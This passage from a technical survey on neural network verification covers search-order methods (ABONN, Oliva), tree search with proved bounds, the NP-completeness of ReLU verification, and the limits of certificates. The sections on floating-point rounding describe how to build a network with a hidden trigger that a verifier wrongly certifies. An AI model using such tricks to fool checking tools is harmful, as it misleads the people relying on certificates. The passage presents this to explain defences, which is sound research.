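The abstract gives maximum speed-ups over the baselines of 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. The main text describes speed-ups of around 1 to 5 times on MNIST and around 20 to 80 times on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the maximum of 24.7. The average running times do not resolve this discrepancy, because they seem to leave out failures and so cover a different set of problems for each tool. On the larger MNIST network, for example, the breadth-first version failed on 45 of 104 problems but has an average of only 201 seconds. Counting those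 failures at 1,000 seconds each would put the average above 430. The number of problems each tool solved is therefore better evidence.

The breadth-first version is also a fairer baseline than α,β-CROWN, because the experiments ran on an eight-core processor with 16 GB of memory and α,β-CROWN is designed for a GPU. A tool that bounds hundreds of cases in one batch has less to gain from choosing the best one first.

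### Oliva and the case for randomness

Several of the same researchers then developed Oliva, described in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025). Oliva uses ABONN's score without the bonus for neglected cases.

Oliva's greedy version always splits the open case with the highest score, so apart from ties it makes the same choices as ABONN with c set to zero. Fukuda and colleagues had tried that setting and found it slightly better than c = 0.2 in one of three tests and worse in the other two.

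The second version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many apparently bad moves early on and fewer later. At each branching, it computes

exp(−(difference between the two rewards) / temperature)

and, with that probability, chooses between the two children by a fair coin toss. Otherwise it takes the child with the higher reward. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent per iteration. If the rewards differ by 0.1, the less promising child has a 45 per cent chance at the start, 38 per cent after 100 iterations and 6.5 per cent after 300. A closed child has a reward of −∞, so its chance is always zero.

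Zhang and colleagues state that both versions are sound and complete, because they change only the order of the cases. Their proof assumes that once every ReLU has a fixed state, a negative bound always comes with a real counterexample. This holds for the linear-programming bounds in their experiments, but not for every kind of bound propagation, as we saw earlier with the network h.

They tested Oliva on 690 problems, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Speed-ups are relative to a breadth-first version with the same bounds.

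| Network | Problems | Solved breadth-first | Solved by greedy Oliva | Solved by annealing Oliva | Median speed-up, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 |

The greedy version's largest speed-up was 81 times, but the median over all problems was 2.2 times. In the worst case, on the larger MNIST network, it took about 50 times as long as the breadth-first version, so the abstract's claim that a change of order "will not lead to a performance degradation" is too strong. On an unsafe problem, the breadth-first order may reach the counterexample sooner.

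Zhang and colleagues criticise ABONN for following a fixed policy. If its score favours the wrong part of the tree, running it again changes nothing, whereas the annealing version of Oliva takes a different route with each random seed. They compared the two on 34 unsafe problems. On many of those that needed more than 300 seconds, repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample and ABONN did not. On one problem, ABONN failed even when allowed to run past the time limit.

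Repeated runs help on hard unsafe problems, but five runs take up to five times the computing time. In the main comparison, with one run per problem, the deterministic greedy version solved 539 problems and the annealing version 510. If the ball is safe, restarting from scratch gains nothing, because the new run has to close all the same cases again. A program could avoid this by keeping the closed cases as recorded conflicts, as Elsaleh and colleagues do between queries.

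### Separating safe problems from unsafe ones

Both papers report safe and unsafe problems separately, and most of their results fit the argument about order. On the smaller MNIST network, ABONN's times on unsafe problems were less spread out than the breadth-first version's, and the two were almost the same on safe problems. Oliva's median speed-up on unsafe problems was about 2.5 times on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 times on the deep one. On safe problems, Oliva generally took about as long as the breadth-first version.

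The exception is ABONN on the deep CIFAR-10 network, where it was faster on safe problems too. Fukuda and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that their order led the splitting heuristic to better ReLUs. But in the published algorithm, the heuristic uses only the current case, so the order cannot change how a case is split. Either the software passes information between cases in a way that is missing from the published algorithm, or the difference comes from something else, such as which problems each tool finished. Oliva did not show the same gain.

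Greedy Oliva solved 271 problems that the breadth-first version did not. Nearly all of these must contain counterexamples, since search order makes so little difference when the ball is safe. An ordinary attack might also have found those counterexamples, but neither paper lists a gradient attack among its baselines. Zhang and colleagues did include NeuralSAT, with a random attack to catch easy counterexamples, and greedy Oliva solved 226 problems that NeuralSAT did not. Those counterexamples were probably not trivial to find, though a gradient attack would have been a harder test.

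Much of the gain may also come from abandoning the breadth-first order. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems and found average speed-ups between 3.39 and 4.69, with the best at 0.5. At λ = 1 the score depends only on depth, so the greedy version becomes a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Even that setting was at least 3.39 times as fast as the baseline on average. At λ = 0 the rule always splits the case with the lowest bound, the standard best-first order in branch and bound. The combined score improves on these simpler rules, but by much less than the headline speed-ups over the breadth-first baseline.

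### Proved values in game trees

Game programs combined proof with sampling long before ABONN. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver*, by Winands, Björnsson and Saito, adapted tree search to Lines of Action, a board game won by joining all of one's pieces into one group. A game can end suddenly, and often only one narrow sequence of moves wins. Winands and Björnsson explain that plain tree search may misjudge such positions because its averages approach the true values too slowly.

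MCTS-Solver gives a proved win the value +∞ and a proved loss −∞. A position is a proved win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a win, and a proved loss only if every move leads to a loss. The program backs these values up alongside the usual averages and stops sampling branches it has settled. It scored 65 per cent in matches against plain tree search. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) adds proof-number search, which favours positions that seem to need the least work to settle. The combined program won up to 96.2 per cent of its Lines of Action games against plain tree search. These results measure playing strength, not how many positions the programs can prove.

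ABONN's infinite rewards work in the same way, with a counterexample in place of a win. But a game has two opposing players, and to prove a win, a program needs only one good move at each of the winner's turns, so searching in the right order can save a great deal of work. A proof that a ball is safe must cover both cases of every split, so no choice of order can shorten it.

In the pixel-changing game, MCTS-Solver's rule could supply the missing step for closing finished branches.

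### Bounds in a tree with chance events

In planning problems, the next state often depends partly on chance. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the planner chooses an action and each possible next state then has a known probability. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) is about finding the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given goal state. If the goal state is a failure, this probability is the worst-case risk.

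Plain tree search estimates this probability from the share of rollouts that reach the goal. Bounded MCTS still uses those shares to decide where to explore, but it also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability at every state. At an unexplored state, the bounds start at 0 and 1. The program updates both bounds with the exact transition probabilities from the model. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state whose value is known to be 0.2, and with probability 0.1 to an unexplored state. The action's value lies between 0.18 and 0.28, however few rollouts the program has run.

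Loops can keep the upper and lower bounds from ever meeting, even though both remain valid. If two states can lead to each other, each can keep its upper bound at 1 because the other's is still 1. The program therefore merges any group of states that a policy could cycle through forever. After that, the gap between the bounds shrinks below any chosen tolerance with probability one.

Ashok and colleagues compared several mixtures of tree search and bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP), an older method that picks states by simulating likely paths. The most reliable mixture, MCTS-BRTDP, uses UCT's rule inside the tree and BRTDP's rule in the rollouts. They also tested value iteration, which updates every state in the model. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

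| Model | Total states | States explored by MCTS-BRTDP | Seconds, MCTS-BRTDP | Seconds, BRTDP | Seconds, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 22,656 | 7,263 | 6.48 | 6.15 | 1.13 |
| Leader | 237,656 | 137,663 | 15.79 | 15.06 | 8.94 |
| Wlan | 5,007,548 | 530 | 0.07 | 0.08 | – |
| Mer | 17,722,564 | 4,710 | 4.79 | 3.63 | – |
| Comp-wlan | 23,832,932 | 1,794 | 2.25 | – | – |

On the two smallest models, checking everything was faster. On the largest, which Ashok and colleagues had modified to be hard for BRTDP, MCTS-BRTDP explored fewer than one state in 13,000 and still proved the answer to within one millionth. Here the search order does shorten the proof, because the program can skip a region if the chance of reaching it is small enough.

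### CAR-MCTS and the unsampled part of the tree

*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) extends the idea to models whose probabilities are uncertain. Each true probability distribution may lie anywhere within a stated distance of a nominal one. The planner searches for the action with the highest total reward under the worst allowed model.

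Its program, CAR-MCTS, samples possible futures and adds them to a tree. It keeps each sampled outcome's original probability instead of rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, so the missing probability measures how much of the future the tree leaves out. Let H − t be the number of steps remaining, and let m be the sum, over those steps, of the probability that the future is still inside the tree. For any fixed policy, the part outside the tree adds at least r_min(H − t − m) and at most r_max(H − t − m) to the total reward, where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards per step. The theorem takes the worst values of both limits over all allowed models.

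Suppose ten steps remain, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and m is at least 9.2 under every allowed model. If the worst-case reward from the sampled part is 6.0, the true worst-case reward of the policy is between 6.0 and 6.8. These bounds are certain, even though the futures in the tree were chosen at random.

To compare actions, CAR-MCTS computes similar bounds on the best achievable reward after each one. Massas and Indelman assume here that the worst model can be chosen separately for each action at each point in the tree, which makes the results more cautious. CAR-MCTS always explores the action with the highest upper bound. It discards an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and it stops once one action at the root has a lower bound above the upper bounds of all the others. If time runs out first, it returns its best guess together with valid bounds. The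 program can compute the width of these bounds at any time, unlike the constants in the convergence theorems for ordinary tree search.

Massas and Indelman tested the program on Frozen Lake, a grid world in which an agent may slip into holes on the way to a goal. In 50 random expansions of the tree for a fixed policy, the exact value always fell within the bounds. As the number of states grew from 100 to more than a million, planning took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision because the number of simulations was fixed, while another robust planner's time rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. If the probability is spread over more states, the same number of samples leaves more of it outside the tree, so the bounds may be much wider in the larger worlds.

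### What a network verifier needs to know

Each of these methods needs some prior fact that limits what the unexplored part of the tree can contain.

| Method | What it assumes about an unexplored part | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS-Solver | nothing, until it has solved the part | every legal move and the result of every finished game |
| Bounded MCTS | the chance of reaching the goal is between 0 and 1 | exact transition probabilities |
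| CAR-MCTS | every step pays between r_min and r_max | the reward range, the nominal probabilities and a limit on their error |
| ABONN and Oliva | the margin is at least p̂ | the network's weights and a sound relaxation |

For a neural network, bound propagation takes the place of the reward range. Robustness has no counterpart to the transition probabilities, because an attacker chooses the input. In a planning problem, an unexplored state with a probability of one in a million can change the answer by at most one millionth. The lower bound for a robustness ball, however, is the smallest of the bounds for its cases, so one open case with a negative bound prevents a certificate, however small that case is.

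A verifier that stops early can still limit the probability of a changed decision if the changes to the input are random, with a known distribution. Suppose its closed cases contain 99.9 per cent of the ball's volume when it stops. If every point in the ball is equally likely, the chance of a changed decision is at most 0.1 per cent. This limit is certain, unlike one from random samples.

A Lipschitz constant could supply the missing bounds in the pixel-changing game. Under L1, a tree search that stored the A* sum f at each node could report the smallest f among its unextended inputs as a valid lower bound on the grid optimum, whatever rule it used to select moves. But that bound rises only when the search extends the input with the smallest f, which A* always does. UCT might find an adversarial example sooner, but it would not raise the bound when it extended other inputs.

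## Where deterministic guarantees stop

A better search order helps a verifier find counterexamples, but a proof of safety still has to cover every case. No known method keeps the number of cases small for every network, and complexity theory gives reason to doubt that one exists.

### Logic formulas inside networks

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, since a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Here the answer is "yes" if there is a counterexample, which is an input that meets given linear constraints and whose output meets others.

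Their argument translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the logic as follows:

- "not x" is 1 − x;
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise;
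- "and" is the sum of the clause outputs, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the example formula (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies all three clauses, so the network outputs 3. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) fails only the first clause, so the network outputs 2.

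This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude them by adding ReLUs that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test. If every input is ½, each clause receives ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 and outputs 1, so the network reaches its target for every formula, satisfiable or not.

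Their repair uses the distance from ½, which two ReLUs can compute as ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). This equals ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also show that a single hidden layer is enough. For n variables, let

y(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ),

where the second sum runs over the clauses and aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ are the three terms of clause j. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, y is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only at an input that satisfies the formula.

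This becomes an ordinary robustness query when written as the margin n/2 − y(x). The original input has every coordinate at ½, and the L∞ ball around it has radius ½. The margin is n/2 at the original input and falls to zero somewhere in the ball if and only if the formula is satisfiable. In the four-variable example, the margin is 2 at the original input and 0 at (1, 0, 0, 0). A fast algorithm for checking robustness would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

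The proof of the other half of the claim, that verification belongs to NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence, but did not show that some counterexample can always be written with a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which gives the state of every ReLU. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample. The same argument also provides the missing bound on the number of digits.

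### What the theorem implies in practice

Every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. Branch and bound, for example, can produce 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Simplifying the network seldom helps. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays NP-hard if weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), or if each neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does help, because it also limits the number of activation patterns.

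A particular network may be much easier to verify than the worst case. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The collision-avoidance networks in Katz and colleagues' experiments have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns, yet the best tools in the 2026 competition settled every query on them. Users can't tell from the theorem which networks will be easy, so they usually find out by running the verifier.

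Short evidence always exists for an "unsafe" verdict, but probably not for every "safe" one. If every safe ball had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Some valid safety certificates may therefore be too long to write down, whichever verifier is used.

### What is left after a timeout

When a complete verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", so its completeness doesn't help the user. A search for the radius can still keep the bounds it has already proved. In the procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues, a timeout changes neither bound but affects which radius the program tries next. The program returns both bounds at the deadline.

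Suppose this search runs on the two-input network, starting with the counterexample (0.9, 0). It proves radius 0.45, times out at 0.675, proves 0.55 and then reaches the deadline. The user has a certified radius of 0.55 and an upper bound of 0.9. A Monte Carlo tree search stopped at the same moment might have found (0.8, 0.8), which gives a better upper bound, but it would not provide a lower bound.

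An interrupted verifier can return a very weak lower bound. Elsaleh and colleagues assume that the search starts from a radius already known to be safe, and if every later query times out, the search returns that radius. It therefore makes sense to compute a quick Lipschitz or bound-propagation certificate first.

Any procedure that builds on a verifier's answer must also treat "unknown" as "unsafe". Elsaleh and colleagues apply this rule when they look for a small set of input features that fixes the network's decision even if all the others vary freely. If a query times out, the program keeps the features it was testing, so the set it returns is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

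### Proofs over real numbers, programs with rounding

The proofs so far treat numbers as exact. Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double.

Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among the details that made Reluplex fast enough. They also describe a shortcut: if a ReLU's input can fall only slightly below zero, raise the lower limit to zero and treat the ReLU as active. They note that a counterexample found this way is real, but that finding none does not prove safety. The shortcut discards a thin slice of inputs, which may contain a counterexample.

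Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims about an existing network. They started from synthetic inputs and looked for violations nearby, according to *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). The two-input network shows why this helps. Suppose the computer keeps only three significant decimal digits.

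1. Around the origin, the ball of radius 0.5 has a smallest margin of 0.4. Rounding errors are far too small to matter.
2. Move the centre to the synthetic input (0.199, 0.199). The ball of radius 0.5 is still safe in exact arithmetic, but its smallest margin is now 0.002.
3. Run the network at the corner of that ball, (0.699, 0.699). The exact sum of the inputs is 1.398, which the computer stores as 1.40. Subtracting 0.4 gives 1.00, so the computed margin is 1 − 1.00 = 0, a changed decision.

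The verifier's claim is true of the exact function, but the program that runs the network violates it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes an attack that finds adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. This answers a possible objection to the example here, which is that the violation lies outside the certified ball around the origin and so depends on a synthetic input nobody asked about. In the example, a certificate of exactly 0.7 around the origin also fails, because (0.699, 0.699) is inside it, while a certificate of 0.5 still holds. For a given rounding error, the tightest certificates are the most likely to fail.

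### A network built to deceive the verifier

These roundoff errors are tiny, but a network's designer can make them arbitrarily large. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses them to craft networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. This can happen when very large numbers cancel, and an addition to the two-input network is enough to show it.

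Let K = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Single-precision numbers just above K are 2 apart, so K + 1 is halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to K. Adding K, then 1, then −K therefore gives 0, while adding K, then −K, then 1 gives 1.

The new network computes a trigger, s = ReLU(10x₁ − 4), which is 0 until x₁ exceeds 0.4 and reaches 1 at x₁ = 0.5. A second ReLU receives z = K + s − K, where neurons that are always on supply K and −K. The new margin is g(x) − 2·ReLU(z).

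In exact arithmetic, z equals s. At (0.5, 0) the old margin is 0.8 and the new one is −1.2, and the maximum safe radius falls from 0.7 to about 0.43. A verifier that works in single precision and adds from left to right computes z = 0 for every s up to 1. The trigger therefore has no effect in its calculation, and it computes a smallest margin of 0.4 and certifies radius 0.5. If the deployed program uses double precision, the trigger works, so the certificate is false.

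Rounding every upper limit upwards prevents this error. K + 1 then becomes K + 2, so the verifier computes an upper limit of 2 for z and does not certify the ball. Szász and colleagues note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that Zombori and colleagues exploited the mixed-integer solver inside the verifier, and that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness.

### Verified in theory, different when deployed

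Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic proves a statement about the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed program computes a slightly different function. Szász and colleagues exploit that difference to build networks that they say provably mislead every sound verifier they know of. They illustrate the idea with a malicious two-class network deployed in three environments, including an adversarial one where the network swaps the classes.

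A small change to the last example gives the same behaviour. Let z = K + 1 − K, with no trigger, and let the margin be g(x) − 2·(1 − ReLU(z)). In exact arithmetic z is always 1, so the margin is g(x), and a verifier can correctly prove radius 0.7. On a machine that adds from left to right in single precision, z is 0, so the margin drops by 2 everywhere and even the original input changes class. On a machine that cancels the large numbers first, z is 1 and the margin does not drop.

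Programmers rarely control the order in which numbers are added. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the grouping can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. A network that passes a test on the developer's machine may therefore fail on the customer's.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is about this problem for Lipschitz certificates. A general way to allow for rounding is to find a limit e on the difference between the computed margin and the exact one, valid for every input in the ball. Let ĝ(x₀) be the computed margin at the original input. The exact margin there is at least ĝ(x₀) − e, it falls by at most L per unit of distance, and rounding at the new input can take away another e. The program's decision is therefore unchanged up to radius

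(ĝ(x₀) − 2e) / L.

With ĝ(x₀) = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.01, the certified radius of the two-input network falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The loss may be this small for ordinary networks. For the malicious network, e must be at least 2, so the formula gives a negative number and the network correctly gets no certificate. A certificate is valid only if e covers every order of operations that the deployed software might use.

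Compression causes a larger mismatch. Many deployed networks are quantised, which means they store numbers with only a few bits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites findings that verifiers designed for floating-point numbers do not necessarily work for quantised networks. If the two-input network stores its constant 0.4 to the nearest eighth, the constant becomes 0.375 and the maximum safe radius falls to 0.6875. The certificate of 0.7, though correct for the original network, is therefore false for the compressed one.

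### Catching a verifier's mistakes

A false "safe" looks the same to a user as a correct one, so developers need other ways to find errors in verifiers. One way is for a benchmark designer to build a network with a known adversarial example that is hard to find. Any tool that answers "safe" for that network is wrong. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect answer in 2026 was found this way.

A designer could use the 3-SAT encoding to build such tests by choosing a secret assignment, writing random clauses that it satisfies, and turning the formula into a network. The designer would then know one corner of the ball where the margin is zero. If the formula has 100 variables and no other solution, a program that picks corners at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding that corner on each try.

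Disagreements between tools in a competition can also reveal mistakes. But if all the tools make the same false assumption, such as treating the network's arithmetic as exact, comparing their results will not reveal the error.

The third way is to have the verifier write out its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. For the two-input network at radius 0.6, the proof lists the three cases that branch and bound closed earlier, with the facts needed to check each one:

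| Case | Facts the checker combines | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | x₁ ≤ 0.6 and −x₂ ≤ 0.6, so the second ReLU outputs at most 0.8 | margin ≥ 0.2 |
| First active, second inactive | margin = 1.4 − x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.6 | margin ≥ 0.2 |
| Both active | margin = 1.8 − 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 0.6 | margin ≥ 0.6 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole ball, multiplies each inequality by the number that the proof supplies, and adds the results. It does not have to search for those numbers or choose splits. It can use exact fractions, which are slow but avoid rounding errors. If a mistake in the verifier's search, GPU code or solver produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it instead of issuing a false certificate.

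Elsaleh and colleagues describe Marabou as proof-producing, and they cite work from 2022 on generating such proofs and from 2026 on making them smaller. Size matters because a proof needs an entry for every closed case, and the checker has to read them all even though it avoids the search. With a million cases and 1,000 8-byte multipliers per case, a proof takes up 8 gigabytes.

These methods catch different errors:

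| Error | Planted counterexample | Disagreement between tools | Checked proof | Tests on the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug or rounding error in one verifier | if it affects that counterexample | if another tool finds a counterexample | yes | only if a test hits a failure |
| Deployed arithmetic differs from the model | no | no | only if the proof covers the deployed arithmetic | if a test hits an affected input |
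| Property leaves out a real danger | no | no | no | if the tests include that danger |

### One input, one norm, one radius

A robustness certificate covers the ball around a single input. Certifying 10,000 test images therefore gives no guarantee for a new camera image unless it lies in the ball around one of them.

The choice of norm also limits the guarantee. Suppose a verifier has proved that a digit classifier is safe up to an L∞ radius of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Shifting the digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of a stroke, which is an L∞ distance of 1. Most people would not notice the shift, but the proof does not cover it. A verifier can also check shifts or rotations, but someone has to specify them first.

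Some networks have inputs that allow much broader properties. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues take in measurements such as distances, angles and speeds. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues tested this property on all 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

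Even this property concerns a single output at a single moment. To study whole trajectories, Elsaleh and colleagues used queries about a spacecraft-docking controller. Its developers train a second network as a Lyapunov function, whose behaviour along every path certifies that the spacecraft will reach its goal and avoid unsafe states. A verifier searches for states that violate the conditions for this certificate, and training continues with the counterexamples it finds. One full run produced 680 queries, and the verifier could not settle 491 of them without splitting the input region.

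The docking system has four state variables, and engineers can write down what docking safely means. For images, nobody has a formula that describes every picture of a stop sign, so researchers prove statements about small balls around known pictures. A faster verifier would prove more of these statements, but each would still cover only the images close to a known picture.

### Networks too large to verify

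VGG16, the largest network in the competition results described earlier, has 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which were harder to verify, have at most 76,000. Today's large language models are also based on transformers. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the largest of those vision transformers.

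Language models are difficult to verify because they are large and because the property to verify is hard to state. Replacing one word in a prompt can reverse its meaning or leave it unchanged, and the output is usually more text, with no margin between a right class and a wrong one. Trying every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

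Sampling and guided search remain usable at this scale because they only require running the model. A single harmful answer proves that the model can produce one, however many parameters it has. A tester can also run the deployed system, including its actual rounding, compression and filters, which avoids any mismatch between a verified model and the running program. As with small networks, runs without a failure support only an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.
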